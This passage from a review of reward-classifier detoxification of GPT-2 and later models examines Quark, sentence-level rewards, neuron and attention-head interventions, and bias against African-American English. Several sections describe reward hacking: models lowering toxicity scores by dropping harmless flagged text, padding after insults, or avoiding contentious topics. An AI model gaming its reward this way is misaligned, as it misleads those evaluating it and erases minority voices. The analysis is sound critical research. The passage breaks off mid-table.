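Frazier and colleagues also tested the classifier on other stories, which they needed crowdworkers to label. They used plot ideas from *Plotto*, a 1920s manual for fiction writers, and fans' summaries of science fiction such as *Star Trek* and *Star Wars*. Five US crowdworkers labelled each sentence. For *Plotto*, they were told to consider whether the behaviour would be surprising in its context, which is not quite the same as whether it is acceptable, since a burglar's theft is unsurprising but not acceptable. For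 science fiction, they were told to judge by the standards of the fictional world.

The researchers discarded a *Plotto* sentence if more than one worker dissented and a science fiction sentence if anyone did. That left 555 of 900 *Plotto* sentences and 445 of 800 science fiction sentences. The classifier was therefore tested only on fairly clear cases, whereas a language model also generates sentences that people would disagree about.

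Peng and colleagues further tuned the comic-trained classifier on the *Plotto* and science fiction labels. They also added a third corpus, ROCStories, which contains five-sentence stories about everyday life. The classifier transferred poorly to these stories, so they collected new labels, but they do not say who provided the labels.

| Text | Who decided the label | What the label was for |
|---|---|---|
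| *Goofus & Gallant* | The cartoonists | First training of the classifier |
| *Plotto* and science fiction | US crowdworkers, five per sentence | Further training of the classifier |
| ROCStories | Not stated | Training the classifier for this corpus |
| GPT-2's own sentences | 70 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, at least three per sentence | Checking the result |

### How much the comic contributed

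With no training beyond the comic, Frazier and colleagues' BERT classifier correctly labelled 74% of the *Plotto* sentences and 65% of the science fiction sentences. They take this as evidence that norms learned from the comic carry over to other stories.

The evidence is weaker than it looks, because a program that always gave the same answer would have been nearly as accurate as the classifier. The reported precision and recall imply that about 74% of the *Plotto* sentences and about 62% of the science fiction sentences belonged to a single class. The classifier had still learned something useful, because its predictions correlated with the crowdworkers' labels at 0.34 for *Plotto* and 0.38 for science fiction, and a constant answer would have no correlation.

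Tuning the classifier on crowdworkers' labels raised its accuracy to 84% for *Plotto* and 87% for science fiction, and the correlations to 0.54 and 0.75. The classifier was first trained on a comic, but much of its ability to judge these stories came from those labels.

### A loss that seems to point the wrong way

Language models normally learn by reducing a cross-entropy loss. For each word, this loss is −log π(w), where π(w) is the probability that the model gave to the word, so an unexpected word has a large loss. Peng and colleagues average this loss over the n words of a sentence s and multiply it by a punishment factor:

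u(s) = ρβ · (1 − C(s)) · (1/n) Σ −log π(wᵢ).

C(s) is the classifier's output, which is high for normative sentences and low for non-normative ones. The factor 1 − C(s) is therefore largest for the sentences that the classifier rates as least normative. The multipliers ρ and β scale the whole term. The term has no component, such as a KL penalty, that keeps the policy close to the original model.

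The researchers describe the classifier as a source of rewards and punishments, and a larger loss may sound like a punishment. But training reduces a loss, and the way to reduce the cross-entropy loss on a sentence is to make that sentence more likely. If the words wᵢ are the ones GPT-2 has just generated, a training step of size η changes the model's parameters by

η · ρβ · (1 − C(s)) · (1/n) Σ ∇ log π(wᵢ),

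where ∇ log π(wᵢ) is the direction that makes the word wᵢ more probable. Suppose that ρβ = 1. A sentence with C = 0.1 then gets a weight of 0.9, and one with C = 0.9 gets a weight of 0.1. Both become more likely, but the model is pushed nine times as hard towards the bad one.

Probabilities always add up to 1, so trying to raise the probability of every sentence with equal weight has no effect on average. For sentences of equal length, the "1" in 1 − C(s) therefore drops out when the updates are averaged over many sentences, leaving a step that lowers the average value of C. Read this way, the printed formula trains GPT-2 to write more non-normative text.

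An earlier paper from the same group, *Controllable Neural Story Plot Generation via Reward Shaping* (2018), uses the usual formula. Tambwekar, Dhuliawala and colleagues trained a model to steer plots towards a chosen ending, such as a marriage. They multiplied ∇ log P, the direction that makes an event more probable, by the reward for that event, so events with higher rewards got larger updates. In Peng and colleagues' formula, the factor in the same place is largest for the worst sentences.

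At least two explanations would reconcile the formula with its description. The program may have used the opposite sign, so that training made non-normative sentences less likely. Or the loss may have been computed on human-written text instead of GPT-2's own words. The paper refers to a "ground truth index", which could mean the word that came next in a human-written story. In that case, whenever GPT-2 produced something non-normative, it would have learned more strongly from the human text. This would reduce non-normative writing only if the human stories were more normative than GPT-2's, and it would be closer to imitation than to reinforcement learning on the model's own output.

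The code would settle the question, but the paper doesn't link to any, and its publication record lists none. The formula has the wrong direction if it applies to generated words, but human judges found less non-normative text after training, so the program that produced the results probably didn't implement the formula literally.

Frazier and colleagues warned that someone could swap the classifier's positive and negative labels and use it to make GPT-2 produce trolling. A sign error in the loss would have the same effect by accident.

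### What the classifier and the crowdworkers found

Peng and colleagues used a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. They measured what share of its sentences were non-normative before and after training with the classifier, first by the classifier's own verdicts and then by those of the Mechanical Turk workers. The results for two of the corpora were as follows:

| Corpus and judge | Before | After | Relative reduction |
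|---|---|---|---|
| ROCStories, classifier | 64% | 26% | 59% |
| ROCStories, people | 58% | 23% | 60% |
| Science fiction, classifier | 35% | 16% | 54% |
| Science fiction, people | 27% | 18% | 33% |

The workers' judgments are the independent evaluation, and for ROCStories they confirm nearly all of the gain measured by the classifier. For science fiction, the drop was 19 percentage points according to the classifier but only 9 according to the workers.

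Before training, the classifier labelled more of the science fiction sentences non-normative than people did (35% against 27%), but afterwards it labelled fewer (16% against 18%). Reward exploitation would produce this pattern. Training would remove harmless sentences that the classifier wrongly labels non-normative, which lowers the classifier's figure but not the human one, and would leave in the non-normative sentences that the classifier misses.

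Chance could also explain the fall from 27% to 18% on science fiction, because the test sets were small. A fall of that size would need about 165 independently judged sentences from each version of the model to be statistically significant by the usual standard. The much larger fall on ROCStories would need only about 15. The ROCStories result is therefore fairly secure, but the real improvement on science fiction could be anywhere from modest to very small.

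Across all the data sets, the classifier agreed with human judgments of generated text 81–90% of the time. It was wrong about 10–19% of sentences, about the same share that it still called non-normative in the science fiction output after training. At that point its errors mattered as much as what it was measuring, so further training against the same classifier would have been hard to justify without new labels.

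A storyteller also may not want a lower share of non-normative sentences. Frazier and colleagues note that villains in ordinary fiction regularly break social norms. One of their examples of a non-normative science fiction sentence describes a commander opening fire on two enemy forces while they are distracted. The classifier scores the behaviour in a sentence regardless of whether the story presents it approvingly, so a model can raise its reward by leaving out villains and battles. The human judges also labelled single sentences in this way, so the change would appear as an improvement in their figures too.

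### Sentiment is a poor substitute

Sentiment classifiers were already common as rewards in 2019, and they could have been used to teach good behaviour if good behaviour went with a positive tone. Peng and colleagues tested for this link by comparing their classifier's labels with SentiWordNet, a dictionary that gives word meanings positive and negative scores. The two agreed on 53% of sentences, compared with 50% expected by chance. The comparison did not involve human raters, so some of the disagreement may come from classifier errors or from the crudeness of adding up word scores.

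*The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment* (Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues, 2025) released the comic as a public dataset and tested a ready-made sentiment model on 555 of its sentences. The model matched the cartoonists' labels 62% of the time, barely above the 61% that Frazier and colleagues had got from BERT without training it on the comic. BERT trained on the comic reached 94%.

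Some of that 32-point gap must come from BERT's training on the comic, since the sentiment model was not trained on it. BERT also does not reliably reach 94%. It reached only 73% when trained on 655 of the 819 sentences that come with a usable picture. The smaller training set does not seem to explain this, since Frazier and colleagues got 91% with only slightly more sentences.

Still, both comparisons support the same conclusion, which makes sense because positive sentiment is different from good behavior. An apology is polite but mentions something unpleasant, and a bully can enjoy himself. A model rewarded for positive sentiment would learn to avoid apologies and could keep writing about cheerful bullies.

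### Whose norms, and in what context

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier reflects American norms. The comic is American, and so were the crowdworkers who labelled *Plotto* and the science fiction summaries. The judges of the final text came from the same marketplace as those crowdworkers, so they could catch the classifier's mistakes about American norms but were unlikely to notice where they differ from other people's norms. Frazier and colleagues suggest retraining the classifier on stories from other cultures, which would require finding stories with equally clear labels.

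The other limit they acknowledge is that the classifier processes one sentence at a time. "He took the money out of the drawer" might describe a theft or a shopkeeper closing for the night. A single sentence can also describe both good and bad behavior. Al Nahian and colleagues found that their classifiers had difficulty classifying a sentence in which a boy tells his father that he thinks he broke his camera and is sorry. Breaking the camera is bad and owning up is good, but the sentence can get only one label.

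The researchers tried to make the labels more informative by asking which social principle each action upholds or violates. They recruited 150 crowdworkers. Each of 400 captioned pictures went to three workers, who chose from a list of 27 principles. Agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.54 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is full agreement). Workers often picked different principles for the same action, and more than one could reasonably apply.

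The researchers considered labels this scattered too hard for a classifier to learn from, so they had OpenAI's GPT-4o choose two principles per action and asked people to check them. In a sample of 100, the checkers accepted at least one principle in 93% of cases and both in 61%. These figures don't show that GPT-4o chose better than the crowdworkers, because accepting one of two suggestions is much easier than independently picking the same principle from a list of 27. The crowdworkers might have done just as well on the easier test.

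The group also used the original classifier to guide agents in small text-based worlds, in *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2021). Later moral classifiers learned from far more crowd judgments than a monthly comic could provide.

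## Lowering GPT-2's toxicity with Perspective's score as the reward

Peng and colleagues built their own classifier, but two later groups used Perspective's score directly as the reward to make GPT-2 less toxic. *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) ranked the model's outputs by the score and trained the model to distinguish the ranks. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) rewarded each sentence according to how much it changed the score. Both groups started from GPT-2-large (774 million parameters) and took their prompts from RealToxicityPrompts.

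### The benchmark

To build RealToxicityPrompts, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) used Perspective to score sentences from web pages linked on Reddit. Toxic sentences are rare, so they took 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's scale. They then cut each sentence in half and used the first half as the prompt.

The model being tested writes 25 continuations of each prompt, and Perspective scores them all. Besides expected maximum toxicity, the benchmark measures toxicity probability, the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more. On non-toxic prompts, the smallest GPT-2 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 48%.

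Both measures depend on the most toxic of 25 continuations, so they are poor guides to how toxic a typical continuation is. If all prompts were equally likely to lead to a toxic continuation, a toxicity probability of 48% would mean that only about 2.6% of continuations were toxic, since 1 − 0.974²⁵ ≈ 0.48.

Gehman and colleagues also compared Perspective's toxicity labels with their own judgments. They agreed with Perspective on 88% of 100 web documents but on only 80% of 100 texts by GPT-2, and the correlation between their judgments and its scores fell from 0.83 to 0.65. The samples are small, but they suggest that Perspective was already less reliable on GPT-2's writing than on web text before anyone used its scores to train GPT-2.

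### How Quark works

Quark is short for Quantized Reward Konditioning. It repeats a simple loop:

1. The model writes a continuation for each of 85,000 training prompts. Perspective scores it, and the reward runs from 0 (toxic) to 1 (harmless).
2. The program sorts all the samples collected so far by reward and divides them into five groups of equal size. Each group has its own marker, a new token that goes in front of the prompt.
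3. The model trains on samples from all five groups, learning to predict each one from its prompt and marker.
4. The model writes new continuations with the marker of the best group in front of the prompt. These join the earlier samples, and the program sorts everything again.

After training, users always put the best group's marker in front of the prompt.

A single round could at most teach the model to write like the best fifth of its original samples. Each further round adds better samples, so the best group improves. When Lu and colleagues drew all the samples from the original model instead, the toxicity probability on their validation prompts was 18.3%, compared with 3.5% for the full method.

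For a continuation y of prompt x from group k, whose marker is mₖ, training maximises

log π(y | x, mₖ) − β Σₜ KL( π₀(· | x, y₍<ₜ₎) ‖ π(· | x, mₖ, y₍<ₜ₎) ),

where y₍<ₜ₎ is the part of the continuation before token t. The first term is the ordinary language-modelling objective. The second is a KL penalty, which Quark computes exactly at each position by summing over the whole vocabulary.

This penalty runs in the opposite direction from the usual one, because it weights each token by its probability under the original model. If a token's probability falls from 20% to 2%, Quark's penalty grows by 0.2 × log 10 ≈ 0.46, while the usual penalty shrinks slightly. If the probability rises from 2% to 20%, the usual penalty grows by 0.46 and Quark's shrinks slightly. Quark's penalty therefore mainly discourages the model from dropping text it used to write, while the usual penalty mainly discourages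 it from adopting text it rarely wrote. Because of this difference, the formula given earlier for the optimal policy does not apply to Quark.

The penalty made little difference at the strength the researchers chose, β = 0.05. Removing it changed expected maximum toxicity from 0.194 to 0.192 and perplexity from 12.7 to 13.3.

Training on all five groups mattered much more. When the researchers used only the best group, expected maximum toxicity fell further, to 0.115, but perplexity rose to 21.9. Diversity, the number of different word pairs relative to the length of the text, dropped from 0.79 to 0.43. This model would have been the better one judged by the reward alone, even though its writing was far more repetitive.

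### Quark and PPO on the same reward

Lu and colleagues also trained GPT-2-large with PPO, using the same Perspective reward. Quark doesn't use PPO's value function or its limit on the size of each step, because the reward only determines which marker a sample gets.

Quark also ignores the scale of the reward. Replacing probabilities with log-odds would change PPO's optimal policy but not Quark's training, because the ranking of samples would stay the same. The disadvantage is that Quark discards the size of the differences in reward, so a fifth of the samples always land in the worst group, even if all of them are harmless.

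The researchers tested the models on 10,000 non-toxic prompts:

| Model | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-large | 0.527 | 52.0% | 11.3 | 0.85 |
| Further training on non-toxic web text | 0.428 | 36.0% | 31.2 | 0.84 |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 12.8% | 32.4 | 0.84 |
| PPO | 0.218 | 4.4% | 14.3 | 0.80 |
| Quark | 0.196 | 3.5% | 12.5 | 0.80 |

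Quark and PPO, the two methods trained on Perspective's score, lowered that score much more than the alternatives did, with less loss of fluency. The improvement carried over to prompts for fictional stories, where Quark lowered expected maximum toxicity from 0.572 to 0.193 and PPO lowered it to 0.234.

Every toxicity figure in the table comes from Perspective, which also supplied the reward. The perplexities come from GPT-2-XL, a larger model in the same family, which was not used to compute the reward.

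The first three rows also come from an earlier paper, while the researchers scored their own models with Perspective between January and May 2022, so some of the fall from 0.527 to 0.196 may be due to changes in Perspective. The comparison between Quark and PPO avoids this problem because the researchers trained and tested both themselves. But they did not repeat the training often enough to estimate how much results vary by chance, so the small difference between 0.218 and 0.196 is weak evidence that Quark is better.

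### What human raters noticed

Lu and colleagues also had crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk compare pairs of continuations, one from Quark and one from another model. The workers had passed a qualification test, and three of them judged each of 1,200 pairs. They chose the continuation that was less rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, the one that followed better from the prompt, and the one that was more fluent. The results on RealToxicityPrompts were as follows, with the remaining pairs counting for neither model:

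| Quark compared with | Less toxic: Quark / other | More relevant: Quark / other | More fluent: Quark / other |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-large | 21% / 7% | 22% / 14% | 26% / 19% |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 12% / 12% | 20% / 16% | 23% / 18% |
| DExperts | 14% / 10% | 18% / 18% | 26% / 21% |
| PPO | 12% / 12% | 22% / 14% | 28% / 18% |

These ratings independently confirm that Quark made GPT-2 less toxic. Even with only 100 pairs, a split of 21 to 7 would arise by chance about one time in 80.

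The raters' judgments do not confirm the ranking of the methods. The paper states that raters found Quark less toxic than every alternative, but its figures show Quark tied with PPO and with further training on non-toxic text. The
 second tie is surprising because Perspective gave Quark a toxicity probability of 3.5% and the further-trained model 36%. On the story prompts, Quark did beat both, by 15% to 8% against PPO and by 16% to 10% against further training.

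The tie may partly be because the raters compared single continuations, while Perspective's figures are for the worst of 25. If all prompts were equally risky, the model with further training would write a toxic continuation about 1.8% of the time and Quark about 0.14%. A hundred pairs would then contain about two toxic texts from the first model and probably none from Quark, so most of the raters' choices must have been about milder differences in tone. Showing people each model's highest-scoring continuation for every prompt would have been a better test of whether Quark had removed the worst outputs.

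The ratings also did not measure what the model had stopped writing. In one of the paper's examples, a prompt about an opinion poll begins "At the same time, 37 percent say they". GPT-2 continued it with support for Donald Trump's border wall, and Quark with support for a candidate for state senate. Neither continuation is rude, but Quark's is less controversial. One example doesn't establish a pattern, but a model could lower its toxicity score by avoiding contentious subjects.

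Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their models inherit Perspective's biases. They also point out a risk specific to their method. The model learns what the worst group's marker means, so someone could use that marker to request toxic text. They suggest deleting the markers of the worse groups before releasing a model, which would make such requests harder but not remove what the model has learned.

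### A reward for each sentence

A reward for a whole text does not show which part of it was toxic. Wu and colleagues therefore had Perspective score the text again after every sentence. Let Tⱼ be the toxicity score of the first j sentences and T₀ the score before the first one. Sentence j then receives the reward Tⱼ₋₁ − Tⱼ, which is positive if the sentence lowers the score and negative if it raises it. For a text of n sentences, the rewards add up to

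(T₀ − T₁) + (T₁ − T₂) + … + (Tₙ₋₁ − Tₙ) = T₀ − Tₙ,

because every score in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The reward for the whole text is 1 − Tₙ, so

whole-text reward = sum of sentence rewards + (1 − T₀).

The last term is the same for every continuation of a prompt, so in the formula for the optimal policy it multiplies every probability by the same factor, exp((1 − T₀)/β), which Z cancels. Both versions therefore have the same optimal policy, provided they use the same β and later rewards count as much as earlier ones. The sentence rewards make it easier to find the sentence responsible for the toxicity, but they give the model no new information about what counts as toxic.

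Suppose a text has three sentences and Perspective's score goes from 0 to 0.10, then to 0.70 and finally to 0.60. The sentence rewards are −0.10, −0.60 and +0.10. They add up to −0.60, which is 1 less than the whole-text reward of 0.40. But with a whole-text reward, PPO receives the 0.40 at the last token, in a sentence that lowered the score, and needs many other samples to attribute the toxicity to the second sentence. With sentence rewards, PPO receives the −0.60 at the end of the second sentence.

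The third sentence earns a reward even though the insult is still in the text, because adding harmless text after an insult can lower the toxicity score. The whole-text reward also encourages this padding, so scoring each sentence neither causes nor fixes the weakness.

Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2-large with PPO on both versions of the reward and averaged the results over three runs. The continuations had at most 48 tokens, enough for only a few sentences.

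| Model | Expected maximum toxicity (4 samples) | Perplexity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-large | 0.192 | 9.6 | 0.947 |
| DExperts | 0.136 | 22.8 | 0.932 |
| PPO, whole-text reward | 0.130 | 11.8 | 0.943 |
| PPO, sentence rewards | 0.081 | 9.8 | 0.949 |

These toxicity figures are not comparable with Quark's, because the highest of 4 scores is usually lower than the highest of 25. The researchers do not report a toxicity probability.

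During training, toxicity fell much faster with sentence-level rewards, while perplexity stayed low. Better credit assignment should have this effect, but scoring each sentence requires more queries to Perspective per text.

The difference in the final results is harder to interpret because the two versions used different KL penalties. The researchers tried several settings for each and chose ones that gave similar perplexity, with β = 0.3 for the whole-text reward and β = 0.1 for the sentence rewards. They also found that a lower β leads to lower toxicity, so the weaker penalty may account for some of the improvement from 0.130 to 0.081. But a weaker penalty normally makes text less fluent, and the model with sentence rewards was the more fluent of the two. It evidently achieved a better compromise between toxicity and fluency, though measuring how much of that came from the sentence rewards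 alone would require a run with equal penalties.

The toxicity results also depend entirely on Perspective's scores. The researchers used human raters in a separate question-answering experiment, but not in this one. The toxicity results are good evidence that sentence rewards help a model lower Perspective's score quickly, but much weaker evidence that people would find the text less toxic.

### From Perspective to open classifiers

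Testing one model on 10,000 prompts with 25 continuations each takes 250,000 scores, and Lu and colleagues had needed a higher usage limit from Perspective. Jigsaw considered requests for higher limits only until February 2026, so new projects on this scale became difficult well before Perspective's closure at the end of that year.

Researchers have increasingly turned to open classifiers instead of Perspective. In *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation*, Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens (2024) trained a small reward model on Jigsaw's crowd labels and used it to adjust GPT-2-large's word choices during generation, without changing GPT-2 itself. Perspective and an open classifier gave largely the same ranking of the versions by toxicity, but different toxicity levels. At one setting, the toxicity probability was 1.9% according to Perspective and 7.0%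 according to the open classifier. Absolute figures from different classifiers are therefore not interchangeable, even when both use a threshold of 0.5.

Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024), in *Whispering Experts*, replaced Perspective with an open classifier because Google could change or discontinue the service. The two classifiers agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.66.

### Changing the model's internals

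Much recent work on detoxification uses no reward. Suau and colleagues looked for neurons in a language model that respond more strongly to toxic comments than to harmless ones, using 2,500 comments from Jigsaw's labelled data. The better a neuron separated the two, the more they weakened its output. For example, a neuron that responds more strongly to a toxic comment than to a harmless one 75% of the time keeps half its output. The method still relies on crowd labels to define what counts as toxic, but uses them to select neurons instead of to set a reward. In Mistral-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, it cut measured toxicity from 38.0% to 17.3%, while perplexity rose from 6.2 to 7.0. Human raters found the continuations about half as toxic on average across the models they judged.

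*CausalDetox*, by Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), changes attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in a text to another. The researchers use pairs of toxic and harmless versions of the same sentence to estimate which heads are most responsible for toxic output. They then shift the output of those heads towards its average value for harmless text as the model writes. They measured toxicity with Detoxify, the open classifier trained on Jigsaw's competition data, and had GPT-4o-mini rate fluency.

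With moderate settings, Detoxify's average score for Llama-3-8B fell by 23–28% on three datasets. Two people who did not know which version had produced each text found a 23% reduction, from 0.240 to 0.184. Wang and colleagues take this as confirmation, but they sampled only 60 generations, so the difference amounts to about three texts.

These methods do not train a model against the classifier that grades it, so they have less opportunity to exploit its mistakes than PPO or Quark. Researchers still have to choose how strongly to intervene, though, and a low toxicity score does not rule out damage to the text. When Wang and colleagues doubled both the number of heads and the size of the shift, Llama-3-8B's toxicity on one dataset fell to 0.011, from 0.475 without intervention. But its perplexity more than doubled, and its fluency rating fell from 1.47 to 0.45 on a three-point scale. *Do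 Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for a method that removes toxic directions from a model's internal representations.

Newer methods try to reduce this damage by intervening less often. In *GAPS*, Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026) change a neuron only if it carries information about toxicity and its current value looks more typical of toxic text. They tested Google's Gemma-3 model with 4 billion parameters on RealToxicityPrompts, using an open classifier to identify toxic continuations. Without intervention, 6.5% of continuations were toxic. An existing method that decides when to intervene, but then changes every neuron, reduced this to 3.5%. Adding the selection of neurons reduced it to 0.5% under the same limit on lost capability. The researchers measured capability by perplexity on Wikipedia text and performance on MMLU, a test of general knowledge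 and reasoning.

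## What detoxification does to text by and about minorities

The crowdworkers who rated Quark's text could not tell what the model had stopped writing. Two studies from 2021 looked for this kind of loss, and both found that methods that lower toxicity scores also make a language model worse at handling African-American English and harmless text about minorities. The researchers tested filtering, further training on non-toxic text and steering during generation, but not reinforcement learning, so any conclusion from their results about a model trained on a toxicity reward is an inference.

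### The cost in perplexity

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021), Xu, Pathak and colleagues detoxified GPT-2 medium in four ways. They trained it further on non-toxic comments, steered it with PPLM, steered it with GeDi, or sampled ten continuations and kept the one that a classifier rated least toxic. All four methods relied on the Civil Comments labels.

The researchers then measured the models' perplexity on tweets. To compare dialects, they used pairs of tweets with the same content, one in African-American English and one in white-associated English. They also collected 1,000 tweets that mention minorities, using words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

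PPLM raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on non-toxic tweets in white-associated English and by a factor of 4.3 on the tweets that mention minorities. Because the difference compounds with every token, the second factor reduces the probability of a 20-token tweet about 1.7 million times more than the first.

Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on white-associated English. As Xu and colleagues increased the strength of GeDi, a detoxification method, this ratio rose to almost 400.

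The test may understate the damage because the researchers used Perspective to remove toxic tweets from the test sets, which also removed harmless tweets that Perspective wrongly rates as toxic. A detoxified model probably handles those tweets worst.

Biased labels may not explain the whole gap. The methods learned from comments on news sites, but the tests used tweets. If the comments contain little African-American English, further training on them would make the model worse at the dialect even if every label were right. Comparison with a model trained on comments chosen regardless of toxicity would have separated the two causes. This kind of forgetting cannot explain the PPLM result, because PPLM leaves the language model's parameters unchanged.

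Xu and colleagues also had crowdworkers compare continuations from the detoxified models with continuations from GPT-2. The prompts were the first halves of 50 tweets in African-American English and 50 in white-associated English, and three workers judged each comparison. All four methods made the text less toxic, but all except further training also made it less fluent. The continuations were consistently worse for prompts in African-American English, with the largest drop in staying on topic. Workers judged GeDi's continuations to be more on topic than GPT-2's only half as often for these prompts as for those in white-associated English. Many crowdworkers do not know African-American English well, so their ratings of its fluency and style are less reliable than their ratings of whether a text stays on topic.

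### Which texts still get high scores

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, worked with a larger model of 1.4 billion parameters at DeepMind. They tested three methods and their combinations:

- They removed documents from the training data if Perspective scored them above a threshold. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left 22% of the documents.
- They sampled up to four continuations and returned the first that a separate classifier, trained on Civil Comments, scored below 0.01. If none did, they returned the one with the lowest score.
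- They steered the model with PPLM.

Combining the strictest data filter with the output filter cut the probability of toxicity on non-toxic prompts from 44% to 1%, as measured by Perspective. To check this, the researchers had contractors rate 300 continuations from each version of the model, with at least three ratings per continuation. The contractors also found less toxicity on average, so the improvement was real.

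Human raters often disagreed with Perspective about the texts that still scored high after strong detoxification. They considered most continuations with a score above 0.75 harmless. Of the texts that scored above 0.5 after the strictest data filter, 30.2% contained the word "gay".

The share of false alarms grows as detoxification makes toxic text rarer. Suppose a model writes 100 toxic and 900 harmless texts, and a classifier flags 80 of the toxic ones and 9 of the harmless ones, so about 90% of its flags are correct. If detoxification leaves only 5 toxic texts among the 1,000 and the classifier's error rates stay the same, it flags 4 toxic texts and about 10 harmless ones, so fewer than a third of its flags are correct. Lowering the toxicity score further will mostly remove harmless text.

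Welbl and colleagues also measured each model's loss per token, which is the logarithm of its perplexity. Data filtering raised the loss on all the text they tested, but not equally:

- **Gender.** The unfiltered model had almost the same loss on Wikipedia sentences about actresses (3.414) and actors (3.412). Filtering raised it more for actresses.
- **Ethnicity.** The unfiltered model had its lowest loss on sentences about Hispanic Americans, yet filtering raised the loss most for this group. The filter had therefore created a new disadvantage instead of enlarging an old one.
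- **Dialect.** The loss on tweets in African-American English was already higher than on tweets in white-associated English (5.53 against 4.77), and it also rose more.

Perspective's scores gave an incomplete picture of the dialects too. When the researchers used tweets as prompts, the strictest data filter reduced the toxicity probability, as measured by Perspective, from 72% to 22% for African-American English and from 59% to 14% for white-associated English. By these scores, the filtered model still writes more toxic text in response to African-American English, but human raters found no such difference. Their average toxicity ratings were 0.02 and 0.04, with standard errors about as large as the ratings.

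Some of what a detoxified model stops writing may not be worth keeping. African Americans can use certain offensive words among themselves without giving offence, but Welbl and colleagues argue that a language model has no identity and should not use such words at all. They acknowledge that this would be wrong for some applications. Their argument applies to reclaimed slurs, but not to the ordinary grammar of a dialect or to a harmless sentence containing the word "gay".

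### From a false positive to a missing topic

Both groups of researchers trace the damage to classifiers that treat words for minorities and features of African-American English as evidence of toxicity. Because of this error, a data filter removes harmless documents about a minority, so the model trains on fewer of them, and an output filter discards harmless continuations. PPLM and GeDi make certain words less likely as the model writes, and may do so before enough of the sentence exists to tell that a word is harmless.

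GeDi shows why stronger detoxification makes this worse. It multiplies each possible next token's probability by the estimated chance that the text is harmless, raised to a power ω. Suppose one token gets an estimate of 0.9 and an equally harmless one gets 0.5 because it names a minority. At ω = 1, the second token's probability falls by a factor of 1.8 relative to the first's. The factor is about 360 at ω = 10 and about 46 million at GeDi's default of 30. Xu and colleagues found that the default gave almost infinite perplexities, and used ω = 0.3 for their main comparison.

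Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has a similar optimum. If the reward is the logarithm of the estimated chance that a text is harmless, the formula for the optimal policy becomes

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · P(harmless | y)^(1/β).

The exponent 1/β replaces ω, so a weaker KL penalty should amplify the classifier's bias just as stronger steering would. The formula applies to whole completions instead of single tokens, which could reduce the harm because the classifier can use the whole sentence. The policy also learns from its own outputs, so it is less likely to forget a dialect merely because news comments lack it. But it trains directly on the classifier's score, often over hundreds of thousands of samples, and the change is permanent. The size of the effect is therefore harder to predict than its direction.

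Perplexity can also miss this kind of avoidance. Welbl and colleagues prove a limit for output filters. If a filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, the filtered model gives each text at least ε times its old probability. For a text of n tokens, the loss per token can then rise by at most

−(1/n) ln ε.

If a filter rejected 99% of texts about women, the per-token loss on a 100-token text about a woman would rise by at most 0.046. Perplexity would rise by less than 5%, although the topic would almost disappear from the output.

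The same applies to a trained policy. In the earlier example with β = 0.1, a harmless sentence that mentioned a minority scored 0.20 lower than another and became more than seven times less likely. If both sentences have 20 tokens, this makes their losses per token differ by only 0.1. So a large rise in perplexity is good evidence of damage, but a small rise does not rule out damage. Counting how often a model mentions a group would be a more direct test.

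### A reward classifier that also recognises identities

Faal and colleagues designed their method, Reinforce-Detoxify, as an answer to these two studies. They reasoned that a classifier with less bias against minorities would be a better reward, and trained BERT on six tasks from the Civil Comments data:

| Task | What the classifier predicts |
|---|---|
| 1 | Whether the comment is toxic |
| 2 | The kind of toxicity, such as a threat, an insult or an attack on an identity |
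| 3 | Which genders the comment mentions |
| 4 | Which religions it mentions |
| 5 | Which races or ethnicities it mentions |
| 6 | Which sexual orientations it mentions |

All six tasks share the same BERT model, and each has its own small output layer. Training ran for two rounds on tasks 2 to 6, then three rounds on all six. The hope is that learning to recognise mentions of a minority will make the model less likely to mistake them for attacks.

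The reward is the output for the first task minus the usual KL penalty, β log(π(y)/π₀(y)). The researchers started with β = 0.1 and set a target of 18 nats (units based on natural logarithms) for the KL divergence. At each update, β rises by up to 1% if the divergence is above the target and falls by up to 1% if it is below, so training moves towards the target rather than just staying under it.

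A divergence target of 18 nats is high for completions of at most 20 tokens. A policy that drops all toxic completions and keeps the harmless ones in their original proportions diverges from GPT-2 by −ln h nats, where h is the share of harmless completions. Even if half of GPT-2's completions were toxic, the divergence would be only 0.69 nats. Eighteen nats would correspond to keeping one completion in 66 million. The target therefore lets the policy diverge far more than removing toxic text requires, enough to avoid whole subjects. The researchers do not report the divergence that the trained policy reached. The penalty had some effect, because without it the model repeated fragments such as "cour cour cour".

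On toxic prompts, expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.64 to 0.17, and the probability of toxicity fell from 70% to 4%. The second-best method, further training on non-toxic text, reached 0.49 and 45%.

### What the results leave open

The multitask classifier recognised toxic comments better than one trained on the first task alone. It found 90% of them, compared with 71%, and 89% of the comments it flagged were toxic, compared with 83%. That means about 114 false alarms per 1,000 toxic comments in the data, compared with 144.

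These figures do not show that the classifier was less biased, because the researchers do not report false alarm rates separately for comments that mention minorities. The training objective also does not require those rates to match the rates for other comments. A classifier that recognises identities well could still treat them as evidence of toxicity. The researchers did not train a policy with the single-task classifier as its reward, so the contribution of the five extra tasks to the final result is unknown.

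To test the language model itself, Faal and colleagues used BOLD, a set of sentence openings from Wikipedia about people of different genders, races and religions. Some of the results were as follows:

| Prompts about | Expected maximum toxicity: before / after | Perplexity of the continuations: before / after |
|---|---|---|
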